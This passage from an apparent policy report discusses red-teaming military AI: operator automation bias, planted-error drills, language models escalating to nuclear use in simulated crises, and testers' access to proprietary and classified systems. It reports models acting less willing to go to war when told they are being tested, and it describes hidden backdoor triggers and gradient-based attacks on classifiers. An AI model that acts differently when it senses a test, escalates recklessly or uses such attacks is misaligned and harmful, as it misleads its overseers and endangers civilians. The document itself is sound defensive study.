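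The objective is what the software maximises or minimises, and one that sounds humane can have disturbing results. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) gave US military cadets a wartime dilemma with five options in *Robots in the moral loop*. About 6 million people would die if all the civilians were saved and all the soldiers sacrificed, and about 4 million would die if the reverse was chosen. An adviser designed to minimise total deaths would therefore recommend sacrificing every civilian. A red team could test what a planning tool actually minimises by giving it pairs of plans that differ only in who dies.

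Daniels and Williams would look for value choices in the training data, the weights inside the algorithm, its outputs and what people feed into it. They point out that the outputs can bias operators, who can also pass their own biases to the system.

### Conduct that is lawful but wrong

Retreating soldiers who haven't surrendered remain lawful targets. Suppose a ceasefire begins at dawn, and at 3 a.m. a decision-support system recommends bombing a column of conscripts driving home. A lawyer might well approve the attack, but many officers would still refuse to order it because the deaths would achieve almost nothing.

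The red team could put a ceasefire notice among the system's documents and check whether the recommendation mentions it. It could also simulate a month of strikes, each one lawful, and check whether together they leave a town without a working bridge, which a lawyer who reviews attacks one at a time could miss.

These tests have no answer key, and an ethicist has no special authority to write one. The ethicist can describe the system's behaviour in plain words and ask the commander or minister whether they would defend it in public. Engineers can then change whatever that person wouldn't defend, and a named person will at least have chosen whatever stays.

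### How much time a person has to refuse

Armed forces often promise that a person will approve every strike. A red team can test this promise, starting by measuring how much time that person has for each decision.

The reported pace on the first day of the Iran campaign was 1,000 targets in 24 hours. If all of them needed a review that day, one would arrive every 86 seconds, and the time for each review would depend on how many teams shared the work. Kane and Chaudhry also cite a book on Project Maven for a capacity of 5,000 targets a day, which would be one every 17 seconds.

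| Review teams on duty | Time per target at 1,000 a day | Time per target at 5,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 17 seconds |
| 5 | 7 minutes | 86 seconds |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 100 | 2 hours 24 minutes | 29 minutes |

The table is arithmetic and does not describe actual practice. The number of US review teams isn't public, and not every target was new that day. The table also assumes that the teams never stop, but keeping 20 on duty around the clock in eight-hour shifts would take 60 teams. Still, "a human reviewed each target" could mean anything from a glance to a half-hour discussion, so a red team should get the real review times from the unit's logs and test people at that speed.

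The team should also measure how hard it is to refuse a target. If approval takes one click while refusal takes a written explanation and a call to a superior, tired officers will approve more. Observers in an exercise can time both and note whether a refused target returns to the queue for someone else to approve.

An approval rate of 99 per cent may mean that the software is very good or that officers have stopped checking its recommendations. To tell the difference, testers need to know which recommendations are wrong.

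### Planting wrong recommendations among right ones

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test in which an investigator secretly puts mistakes into an AI system's advice and watches whether the user rejects them, much as companies send fake scam emails to their own staff. Under the paper's definition, a user who accepts bad advice is over-reliant only if they would have solved the problem better alone, so the test needs a comparison group that works without the AI.

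For a targeting system, the red team could give 50 operators 200 recommendations each, of which 198 are right and 2 are wrong. One error might be an outdated building record and the other a covered farm lorry labelled as military. The operators must be able to find each error from the information on the screen, or the test measures luck. Some operators get 90 seconds for each recommendation and others get much longer.

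If testers plant 100 errors among 10,000 recommendations and the operators catch 80, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the catch rate is about 71 to 87 per cent. In practice it is somewhat wider, because a careless operator may miss more than one error. The testers also have to count how many of the 9,900 correct recommendations the operators reject, because an operator who refused everything would catch every error. They also need a comparison group working without the AI. If that group avoids only 60 of the same 100 errors, the AI has helped, even though 20 errors got through.

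Planting 20 errors in each set of 200 would be cheaper, but operators would soon learn to expect them. Research on automation has consistently found that people miss more of a system's errors when it is almost always right, according to a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera. A test with too many errors would therefore make operators look more watchful than they are.

The red team can also vary the surrounding information. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis. To test this on a smaller scale, the team could keep the same planted error and raise the number of accompanying reports from 5 to 50.

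Hunter and colleagues say that military drills must be run only in training, since a planted error in a real operation could kill someone. This makes the drills somewhat less realistic, because people who know they are in an exercise may check more carefully. They suggest long sessions to imitate the strain of real watch-keeping. They also warn that users may over-correct and start rejecting good advice, and recommend a debriefing after each drill. The proposal has not yet been tested in a trial.

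An outside team would be useful here mainly because it could choose the errors without telling the unit. It should report group results without names, because otherwise commanders may use the drill to punish individuals. If 40 out of 50 operators miss the same outdated record, the fault is probably in the screen.

### What experiments show about automation bias

The best evidence on future officers comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, had 7 or 10 seconds to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy from their wings and tail. An AI or a human analyst then gave advice, sometimes wrong, and the cadets could change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education, who had done the same task in 2022.

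The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of the easier trials and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. These percentages seem to include trials in which the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues count 516 cadet trials, close to the roughly 524 expected for all AI advice, right or wrong, from 236 cadets with five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions. Their adjusted estimates for wrong advice alone are about twice as high: 8.3 per cent for cadets (95 per cent interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 per cent for civilians (15.0 to 21.3).

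They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make undue distrust a much bigger problem than undue trust. This figure is doubtful for the same reason, since a cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept the answer may have been counted as rejecting the advice. Undue distrust can kill people, though. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew had overridden a combat system that identified the airliner correctly.

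The cadets showed about half as much automation bias as the civilians. Kahn and colleagues think military training probably helps, but say they can't prove it. The cadets were much better at the task to begin with, scoring 77 per cent in practice against 52 per cent for the civilians, who would have got about 50 by guessing. The gap in bias remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores, but that adjustment can't fully correct for civilians who weren't trying. The experiment also tested only whether people act on wrong advice, not whether they miss a danger because the system stayed silent.

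People did far worse in Holbrook, Holman and colleagues' *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). In the first of two experiments, 135 participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, with symbols marking enemies or civilians. They then had to remember which symbol had gone with one of the images, and a robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. When it disagreed, participants changed their identification 58 per cent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs, so such a disclaimer evidently offers little protection.

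Holbrook and colleagues didn't intend their task to model real targeting, and they used a talkative humanoid robot. But the gap between 8 per cent and 58 per cent probably depends more on whether people could check their answers than on the use of a robot. In the easier West Point trials, cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide. Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory, and those who changed their minds had been less confident to start with. If this explanation is right, letting operators see the original picture and its date would help more than telling them to stay alert.

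Experience in the job may not stop people from following bad AI advice either. In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), airline pilots had to choose an airport for a diversion, and in one scenario the AI recommended a poor one. Six of eight pilots who saw the recommendation chose that airport without considering traffic, compared with one of eight who had no AI. With groups this small, the increase in risk could be anything from none to nearly fortyfold. Four of another eight pilots made the same mistake with a version that only highlighted hazards, which suggests that AI may influence pilots' choices even when it doesn't recommend an airport.

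Advice can change moral judgements as well as factual ones. The 62 cadets in Tossell and colleagues' study had worked with either a robot or a human adviser for three months before they faced the dilemma about soldiers and civilians. After the adviser urged them to minimise total deaths, 30 of the 62 changed their answer, a large effect (r = 0.58). The share was almost the same for the robot (49 per cent) and the human (48 per cent). When the same adviser then argued for protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 changed again, and 16 returned to their original answer.

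No group answered the question repeatedly without advice, so some of the change in answers may have come from being asked three times. The similar results for robot and human advice also suggest that the weakness applies to advice in general. Even so, the order and wording of a recommendation can matter. Tossell and colleagues recommend showing competing values together, and a red team could check whether a system does this or presents one plan as the obvious answer.

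### Whether language models escalate crises

A commander who reads one plan at a time depends heavily on what the model tends to propose. Researchers have studied these tendencies mostly by letting models play national leaders in simulated crises. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. All five escalated, and most occasionally chose extreme violence or nuclear weapons, although peaceful actions were more common than violent ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes similar results from 12 models in 2025, though those models are now out of date.

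Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 simulated nuclear crises against each other and against copies of themselves. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action from a ladder of 30 options. The action did not have to match the stated intention. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Full nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two cases came from a rule that sometimes replaced a player's action with a more violent one to imitate accidents. No model used any of the ladder's eight options for conceding or surrendering.

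In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time without a deadline and every time with one. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) mentions other research suggesting that models tend to escalate under time pressure. Payne's results are consistent with this, but the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

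League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected to see nuclear use, since at least one side had used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of Payne's games. At first, though, two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute found ways out of the crisis, even after the researchers gave one of them extra tactical weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only after that side was given an explicit objective, to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson made only a few runs of each version, and they also let players write their own moves instead of choosing from a list. They say they can't tell which difference mattered. If the objective did, a staff officer who types "find a way to win this" may get more dangerous advice than one who types "what are our options?", and a red team can easily test that.

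*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues at CSIS and Scale AI, is the largest recent study. It tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 151 scenarios. The researchers varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. They chose to use them in under 2 per cent of answers, and Claude never did.

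This looks far more reassuring than Payne's 95 per cent, but the two figures count different things. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions each. If a player had an independent 2 per cent chance of choosing nuclear use at each decision, nearly half of such games would include it. Repetition could therefore explain part of the gap, and differences in the opponents, scenarios and models presumably explain the rest.

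Jensen and colleagues' most useful result for testers is that models often answered inconsistently. All five answers to a crisis question agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the questions, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, which an officer who asked only once would not see. Consistent models were not necessarily restrained, since Gemini was the most consistent in crises and also chose nuclear use most often. Models chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent when advising the United States, though some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. Language may also matter. Jensen and colleagues cite work, apparently *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), in which some models recommended a strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese.

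All these results could be too optimistic if models behave better when something in the prompt indicates a test. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, how willing they were to start a war on a scale from 0 to 100. The scenarios covered every combination of high and low values for five factors, such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims. Half of the 12,800 prompts began with the extra sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values".

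That sentence cut average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3, and willingness fell in every model. It also changed the most important factor in many of the answers, from the chance of success, which mattered most for 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, to civilian victims, which mattered most for 12 with it. This was mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support, not because they all gave more weight to civilian victims. The sentence was unusually blunt, and the experiment doesn't show that any model was deceiving anyone. But a red team should write its cases to look like ordinary staff work, and run some of them with and without signs of a test. If the answers differ, those given without signs of a test are the better guide to what officers will get.

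### What simulated crises can show about real advice

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object that games played only by language models reveal something about the models but very little about human crises. Wargames exist to study how people judge and argue under pressure. The models were also trained on skewed text, in which theorists write at length about threats and resolve, governments exaggerate their readiness to use nuclear weapons, and few authors explain how to accept a defeat. Panda and Reddie are therefore not surprised that models escalate in games.

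RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* offers a partial reply. It found that nuclear use in model simulations usually stayed limited, and it reached similar conclusions from tabletop exercises. This agreement supports the simulations, but only weakly, because the same analyst interpreted both.

The objection matters less for a red team than it first appears, because the model is part of the system under test. Its behaviour is worth knowing even if it resembles nobody's, and its faults matter even when they are unsurprising. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, sensibly argues that wargames can serve as stress tests that expose failures in models that influence decisions, but can't by themselves show that a model is safe to use. For that, Matlin wants a safety case, a documented argument that outsiders can audit.

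None of these studies put a person between the model and the decision. Payne's models played presidents, whereas a model in a military headquarters would advise an officer who might ignore it. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and they acknowledge that a model with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the bare versions they tested. Scale AI says in *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) that AI should augment human judgement in national security, not replace it. If so, tests should measure how much a model's advice changes what people decide.

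A red team could do this by giving the same crisis to groups of officers, some with the model and some without. A third set would get a version that the testers had secretly instructed to favour escalation, which would turn the wargame into a planted-error test. If 20 per cent of groups escalated without the model and 40 per cent with it, the testers would need about 80 groups of each kind for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Few armed forces could spare that many officers for a full wargame, but it would be much easier to find individual officers to work through half-hour scenarios. The testers could start with those and save the full wargame for the scenarios in which the model's advice had changed the most officers' minds.

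## Access to proprietary systems

The company that owns a planning tool or a target classifier can block independent red-teaming by refusing to let outsiders use the system, or weaken it by showing the red team very little. States add their own secrecy rules, but a company can refuse access even when nothing about the system is classified.

### One classifier at three levels of access

With black-box access, testers choose what goes into a system and see only what comes out. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as the scores behind each label, and some documents. With white-box access, testers see the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), the code, the training data and the design records.

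Suppose a red team gets black-box access to the reconnaissance drone's classifier. It could find the tarpaulin fault by photographing the same farm lorry with and without a tarpaulin, but it would have to guess at the cause. It would probably miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that someone has planted to make the model malfunction. If the trigger were a painted mark in one of 8 colours, 6 shapes, 10 sizes and 50 positions, there would be 24,000 possible marks, and a team that tried 1,000 of them would have about a 4 per cent chance of including the right one. The team also couldn't detect near misses, because a bus that the classifier only just labels as civilian gets the same label as one that it labels with high confidence.

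With grey-box access, the team might see that a tarpaulin raises a lorry's score for "military lorry" from 10 to 45 per cent without changing the label. It could then add mud and shadow until the label changed. It might also learn from the maker's test summary that nobody had tried the classifier in snow. But the team couldn't see the training pictures, so it wouldn't learn that most of the covered lorries in them belonged to armies. It could also miss a backdoor triggered by a particular mark if the scores hardly moved until the complete mark appeared.

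White-box access would let the team search the training pictures and find the cause of the tarpaulin fault. The team could also calculate the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the score. A team that saw only scores could estimate the gradient by changing one pixel at a time, but for a black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 pixels this would take about 10,000 queries for each step of an attack. With the weights, the team could get the whole gradient in one calculation. Even full access to the model would not reveal problems outside it, such as a worn lens, a slow radio link or a crew that accepts every label. No method is certain to find a well-hidden backdoor in the model itself.

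Researchers draw the lines between these levels in different places. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats training data and documents as a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. The distinction matters because a company could hand over the weights but keep the training pictures, and the team would then struggle to explain the tarpaulin fault. Researchers also disagree about whether grey-box access includes fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples. Casper and colleagues exclude it from ordinary grey-box access, while *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) includes it. An agreement that promises only "grey-box access" could therefore lead to a dispute, and it would be safer to list what the testers may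 do.

### Whether black-box access is enough

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is too limited for a rigorous audit. Without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee how a system will behave. Testers also can't examine the system's parts separately. If a drone's software hides every "military" label near a hospital, a black-box team can't tell whether the classifier recognised an ambulance or labelled it "military" and a filter hid the label.

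Attacks on language models provide good evidence that white-box methods, which use a model's weights, are powerful. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using the weights of an openly available model, then tried them on the closed models. This also shows that a red team can get part of the benefit of white-box access without the owner's help. To test a drone that identifies vehicles, for example, the team could train its own classifier on public pictures of vehicles, design camouflage against it and try the camouflage on the drone. An enemy could do the same, so keeping the weights secret gives the drone only limited protection.

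*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box access works on any kind of model, carries fewer risks than deeper access, and shows how the system would behave in practice. The last advantage is especially important for weapons, because a black-box test can include the whole drone, with its camera, radio and crew, whereas white-box work on the model usually takes place on a server.

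The two papers are compatible, because a minimum level of access may not be enough. Casper and colleagues also concede that some black-box methods compete well with white-box ones against language models, and tools for interpreting a model's internals are still imperfect. Both sides of the wider debate have a stake in the outcome. Three of the paper's authors worked for Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models and would benefit from wider access. Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, a claim that Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated.

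Black-box access is enough to prove that a system has a fault, but it gives poor evidence that no serious faults remain. White-box access gives better evidence, though not proof, and SABER's planned comparison of access levels may show how much better.

Testers also need time. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about a week to test Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In one to three weeks, evaluators can usually find only the obvious weaknesses, because they don't have time to design new tests or repeat the ones that went wrong. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 working days, or about 28 calendar days, as appropriate for most evaluations. The Pentagon aims to field models within 30 days of their release, so even if it began a 20-working-day evaluation on the release date, it would have about two days to act on the results.

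### The RUSI framework

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, RUSI, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to set out the security risks of outside access. It draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some of them from AI companies, and adopts three access levels from Charnock and colleagues. AL1 combines black-box access with minimal information, AL2 grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 white-box access with comprehensive information. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and AL3 where, for instance, a model's release depends on the evaluation. By that standard, a targeting model would need AL3.

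Hurel and colleagues use a matrix to set types of access against seven security risks. An adversary could steal a working copy of the model, learn enough about its training to build a similar one, tamper with it, or get round its safety controls. The other three can arise even with honest testers: someone accidentally exposes sensitive material, a thief steals a tester's login, or access stays open after the job ends. The matrix also has a column for weaponisation, the harm someone might later do with the model. The paper refers to six types of access in its summary and seven in its main text, while the matrix has eight rows because it separates training data from evaluation data.

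A "high" rating means the access is a main route to the harm, "medium" means it makes the harm meaningfully easier, and "low" means it contributes indirectly. A dash means no rating.

| Type of access | Theft | Rebuilding | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards | Weaponisation | Accidental exposure | Stolen login | Lingering access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions and reading answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
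| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Settings and instructions | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
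| Connected tools and software | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing equipment | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

Even black-box access creates some risk of theft, since someone can send a model thousands of queries and train a copy on the outputs. Permission to change the model is the most dangerous kind of access, but a red team could do most of its work on the drone's classifier without it. Calculating a gradient requires only read access to the weights. To test the effects of poisoned training data, the team could use a separate copy that the maker deletes afterwards.

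The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative, rather than counts of past incidents. Few of the incidents they describe involved an outside evaluator. The closest is Meta's 2023 release of its LLaMA model to approved researchers. The full model, including its weights, later appeared on a public file-sharing network. Meta had given the researchers the model itself, which a supervised test would not do.

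The framework proposes technical, procedural and contractual safeguards for each risk. Its safeguards against theft, for example, include computing environments from which nobody can export files, security screening and a duty to destroy data afterwards. Under the framework, the developer is responsible for all the technical safeguards and shares most of the others with the evaluator. The developer alone also reviews the pattern of an evaluator's queries to guard against copying. This makes sense for security, but it lets the drone's maker see which attacks the red team is trying and correct those cases before the test ends. The military buyer could reduce this problem by keeping the logs itself and freezing the version under test.

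Google supported the project. Hurel and colleagues state that their paper doesn't necessarily represent Google's views, and nothing in it suggests that Google dictated the ratings. But Google sells the kind of model that the framework covers and has an interest in how much outsiders may see. Hurel and colleagues argue for meaningful outside access. They include a detailed matrix of what could go wrong when evaluators get access, but no equivalent for the faults evaluators would miss without it. They also don't specify how much access is sufficient, which is what companies and testers are most likely to argue about.

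### How far the framework fits military systems

Hurel and colleagues limited the framework to closed, general-purpose frontier models, so it covers many of the language models that the Pentagon is buying but not the drone's classifier. They also considered only evaluation companies and independent researchers, not government regulators or law enforcement. A red team from a public body with legal powers over the developer would need different rules, because it might be able to demand access instead of negotiating for it.

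Much of the framework would still apply to the drone. A login should expire when the test ends, whether it opens a chatbot or a classifier. But some of the ratings would change. Evaluation results rank among the less risky types of access for a frontier model. For a weapon, a report showing that covered lorries confuse the classifier could be more useful to an enemy than the weights, because the enemy could use it the same day without any engineers. The column on bypassing safeguards would matter little for a classifier that can only output one of three labels.

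An enemy that stole the drone's weights could try thousands of paint patterns on a computer and send out only the vehicles that the classifier missed. Soldiers could die as a result, whereas a rival that stole a language model could take customers and revenue from its developer. The armed forces should therefore help decide how well the test site protects the model, but the framework gives military buyers no role in that decision.

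### Why companies refuse, and what could reassure them

Companies worry about the theft of model weights, which may have been expensive to train, and about trade secrets in the rest of the design. An evaluator who works for several developers could unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. But Casper and colleagues argue that employees may pose a greater risk of this, since developers regularly hire each other's staff. The RUSI paper gives the example of a former Google employee whom US prosecutors charged with stealing secrets about the company's AI computing centres.

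Liability is harder to deal with, because after a wrongful strike, a red team's written finding about tarpaulins could show a court that the drone's maker had known of the fault. Deeper access makes such findings more likely. A company may also resent the cost of setting up the test, supervising the visitors and answering their questions.

Supervised inspection at the company's own site would address much of the worry about theft. Casper and colleagues compare it to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. The drone's maker could set aside a secure room with no outside connection. Testers would leave their phones and drives at the door, run any calculation they liked on the weights, and take out only results that both sides had checked.

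Testers can also work remotely through software that runs their calculations on the company's computers without letting them copy the model. In one version, the company gives them a mock model and mock data to write their tests on, then runs the tests on the real model and returns the results. This resembles using a surrogate system, except that the final figures come from the real one. The company still has to check what it returns, because a tester could combine some outputs to reconstruct the model's weights. Casper and colleagues suggest a procedure for settling disputes over particular requests. A neutral person would have to run it, because otherwise the company could reject any request that looked likely to embarrass it.

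Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer that keep data hidden even from the machine's operator, could eventually let each side keep its secrets from the other. Charnock and colleagues think these tools must become more efficient and less cumbersome before anyone can rely on them at scale. For now, the company can use simpler measures, such as giving each tester a login that opens only the files needed for the task, records every action and expires on a fixed date.

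A non-disclosure agreement can protect trade secrets, but a broad one would also let the company suppress the findings. The agreement for the drone could cover the network design and the names of data suppliers, but still let the team report any fault to the artillery unit and whoever appointed the team, in enough detail to reproduce the fault. Financial auditors already work under a similar arrangement. They see confidential records and accept strict limits on what they reveal, and in the United States they must also meet legal rules on independence.

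### Protecting good-faith testers

Testers also face legal risks. A tester who follows a link from the classifier to its data store might open files that belong to another customer. The company could then sue, or threaten to sue unless the tester kept quiet about the weakness. Hurel and colleagues include liability waivers and "safe harbour" terms for good-faith research in their list of contractual safeguards, but they don't develop the idea.

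A safe harbour is a promise not to take action against people who follow agreed rules. For the drone, the company could list the permitted attacks and promise not to sue over them. It would extend the promise to honest mistakes, provided the testers stopped, reported what had happened and deleted any material they weren't meant to have. It would also agree not to end the test because of an unwelcome finding. The promise wouldn't protect a tester who copied the weights or sold details of the fault to an enemy.

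A company can waive only its own legal claims against testers. It can't waive those of a supplier, such as the firm that provided the camera, or promise that prosecutors will ignore laws against breaking into computers. The military buyer and the main subcontractors should therefore also authorise the test in writing. They should ensure that a promise to protect testers doesn't also excuse the maker from responsibility for the faults the testers find.

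The safeguards in the RUSI framework would have evaluators tell the developer about dangerous "dual-use" capabilities within a set number of hours. A similar deadline would be sensible for faults in a weapon, but evaluators should tell the unit operating it at the same time as the developer.

### Why the contract decides

All these arrangements depend on the company's consent, and a military has the most power to get it before signing the contract. Afterwards, the company can charge for every extra document or refuse to provide it. A government also can't pass on rights to outside reviewers that it never bought, and often it doesn't hold the model itself. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases at four US agencies, including the Pentagon, and found that most of the contracts and agreements were for services. When a model runs on the vendor's computers,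 the military that pays for it may have only black-box access.

Maven ran into contract problems after the Pentagon put speed first. Officials told GAO that the Pentagon initially funded the programme without well-defined requirements and then couldn't hold vendors accountable for weekly deliverables. They have since written more specific terms on data rights and were adding performance measures to later contracts. They also gave several vendors small contracts and tested their products before committing to larger contracts. This trial stage is a good time to bring in a red team, because a vendor hoping for a larger contract has a strong reason to cooperate.

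In a civilian case that bears more directly on testing rights, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used an existing contract to buy a planning tool quickly, then found that the contract gave officials no way to make the vendor test the tool after the award. GAO's 13 cases aren't a representative sample, but GAO had already found in 2025 that staff on Pentagon weapons programmes don't always plan properly to get the data rights they need.

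Licence fees can also limit testing. Vendors offered the Army targeting software for its planned XM-30 combat vehicle for around $300,000 per vehicle per year, which would have cost more than $500 million a year for the fleet. The Army rejected this. At that price, a red team that needed five vehicles for a year would have added about $1.5 million in fees, unless the contract provided free copies for testing.

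White House guidance from April 2025 tells agencies to include terms on intellectual property and testing when they buy AI. It also advises that independent evaluators use data that the vendor can't see and that closely resembles the data in real use. This is sound advice, but a red team can rely on it only if the buyer puts it in the contract. The terms for the drone might look like this:

| Subject | Possible term |
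|---|---|
| Testers | The buyer appoints them, and the maker may object only to a conflict of interest |
| Permitted work | Query the classifier, read its scores and weights, calculate gradients and search the training pictures |
| Equipment | Two drones in the unit's current version, with no extra licence fee |
| Time | At least 20 working days, and a shorter test after each update |
| Test pictures | The maker may not see them beforehand or keep them afterwards |
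| Help | A named engineer answers questions within two days |
| Secrecy | Design details stay private, but testers may report every fault to the buyer |
| Subcontractors | The maker obtains the same rights from its own suppliers |

A drone maker that bought its classifier from another firm might never have seen the training images, so it couldn't show them to anyone.

Contract terms that require vendors to support outside testing would raise the price, and a small firm might not be able to spare an engineer. A buyer could require less support when the software only schedules maintenance. GAO recommended that the Pentagon and three other agencies systematically collect lessons from their AI purchases, including useful contract clauses, and all four agreed. Buyers could then copy a testing clause that had worked elsewhere instead of negotiating one from scratch.

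### A British proposal for suppliers

Powell and Oswald (2024), in *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security*, a report from the Alan Turing Institute, suggested that suppliers and national security bodies jointly fill in a "system card" for each AI system. The card would contain evidence on the system's purpose, legal compliance, supply chain, performance, security and ethics. Guidance would explain what counts as good evidence, and agencies would approve a set of testing methods, including red-teaming. Agencies would also write contract clauses requiring suppliers to be open about their systems, and train staff to review the cards.

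Powell and Oswald based the proposal on 28 interviews and a workshop with 11 industry representatives. They had illustrated it only with hypothetical cases, so they wanted agencies and suppliers to try it on real systems. A completed card would help a red team decide what to test first. If the drone's card listed no pictures of covered civilian lorries, the team could start with those. But a supplier would provide much of the evidence and might not know about its system's worst faults, so the team would still need to attack the system itself.

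It is unclear whether any British agency adopted the card. The problem it was meant to solve remained in September 2025, when the British government published a roadmap for AI assurance across the economy. Hurel and colleagues quote the roadmap's finding that evaluators "struggle to access the information they need", partly because companies worry about commercial secrets and security.

### Operation Jailbreak

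In 2026 the US Army persuaded competing arms companies to open part of their systems to each other. It wanted radars, drones, weapons and command software from different makers to exchange data, which they often couldn't do. The Army's *Army and defense sector announce, 'Right to Integrate' hackathon sprint* (2026) named ten companies that had agreed to take part, including Anduril, Lockheed Martin and Palantir. They would send engineers and equipment to Fort Carson in Colorado at no cost to the Army.

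To take part, a company had to expose its interfaces, the defined ways its software exchanges data with other software, to both the Army and its competitors. It didn't have to reveal how its products worked inside. Anduril's Zach Kramer told reporters that the proprietary part could stay inside the radar or weapon, behind a common communication layer, according to DefenseScoop's *Operation Jailbreak* (2026). Some companies were still uneasy, and the Army kept lawyers and contract specialists on hand. The Army didn't answer when DefenseScoop asked how it would stop companies from taking each other's ideas.

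About 600 people from the Army and more than 50 companies joined the first three-week event and opened more than 70 military capabilities, according to the U.S. Army's *Army advances historic, first 'Right to Integrate' hackathon* (2026). The operation ended in late August after a second major event. Ceder (2026) reported in *US Army hackathon sets backdrop for an AUSA focused on autonomy* that the Army then announced it had "dismantled longstanding system silos". This is the Army's own assessment, and it concerns data sharing between the systems rather than their safety.

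Despite the operation's name, its engineers were trying to make systems work together rather than red-team them. But an open interface gives a red team something close to black-box access, along with documents that explain what each message means. A team could send a false aircraft track through a radar's interface and see whether the command software passed it to a missile crew. Such tests are more urgent now that the systems are connected, because an error in one company's sensor can reach another company's weapon.

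The Army's method of getting companies' consent may also be useful. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll phoned company leaders within about 24 hours, because he thought no firm would move first unless it was sure the others would follow. The Army's technology chief, Alex Miller, described the approach as "all carrot", although he had warned that companies with closed interfaces would be shut out. The Army plans to require documented interfaces in future contracts.

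The Army could ask all the companies for testing rights at once, so that no firm had to reveal its faults while its rivals kept theirs hidden. The companies would probably resist this more strongly than a request to open their interfaces. Opening an interface may help a firm sell more radars, because they then work with everyone's missiles, but showing a red team its weights and training data risks a bad report. Few firms would volunteer, so the Army would have to make testing rights a condition of sale.

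## Access to classified systems

A red team may be unable to test a system even if a company has given it the right to do so. If a drone's target list, camera range or error record is classified, only the government can let anyone see it.

### Clearance, need-to-know and secure rooms

A security clearance is a government's decision to trust a person with secrets up to a certain level, made after checking their record, finances and foreign contacts. The main American levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. An agency or a cleared employer has to sponsor each application.

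To see a classified document, a person needs a clearance and a task that requires the document. The second condition is called need-to-know. *Report to the Provost* (Canizares, Dinneen and colleagues, 2006) explains that under federal rules the work must be "essential" to fulfilling a classified contract or programme. Managers at the company or university usually decide whether it is, but the Pentagon can overrule them. A Pentagon office buying a drone could therefore turn away a philosopher with a Secret clearance by deciding that the philosopher's work isn't essential to the programme.

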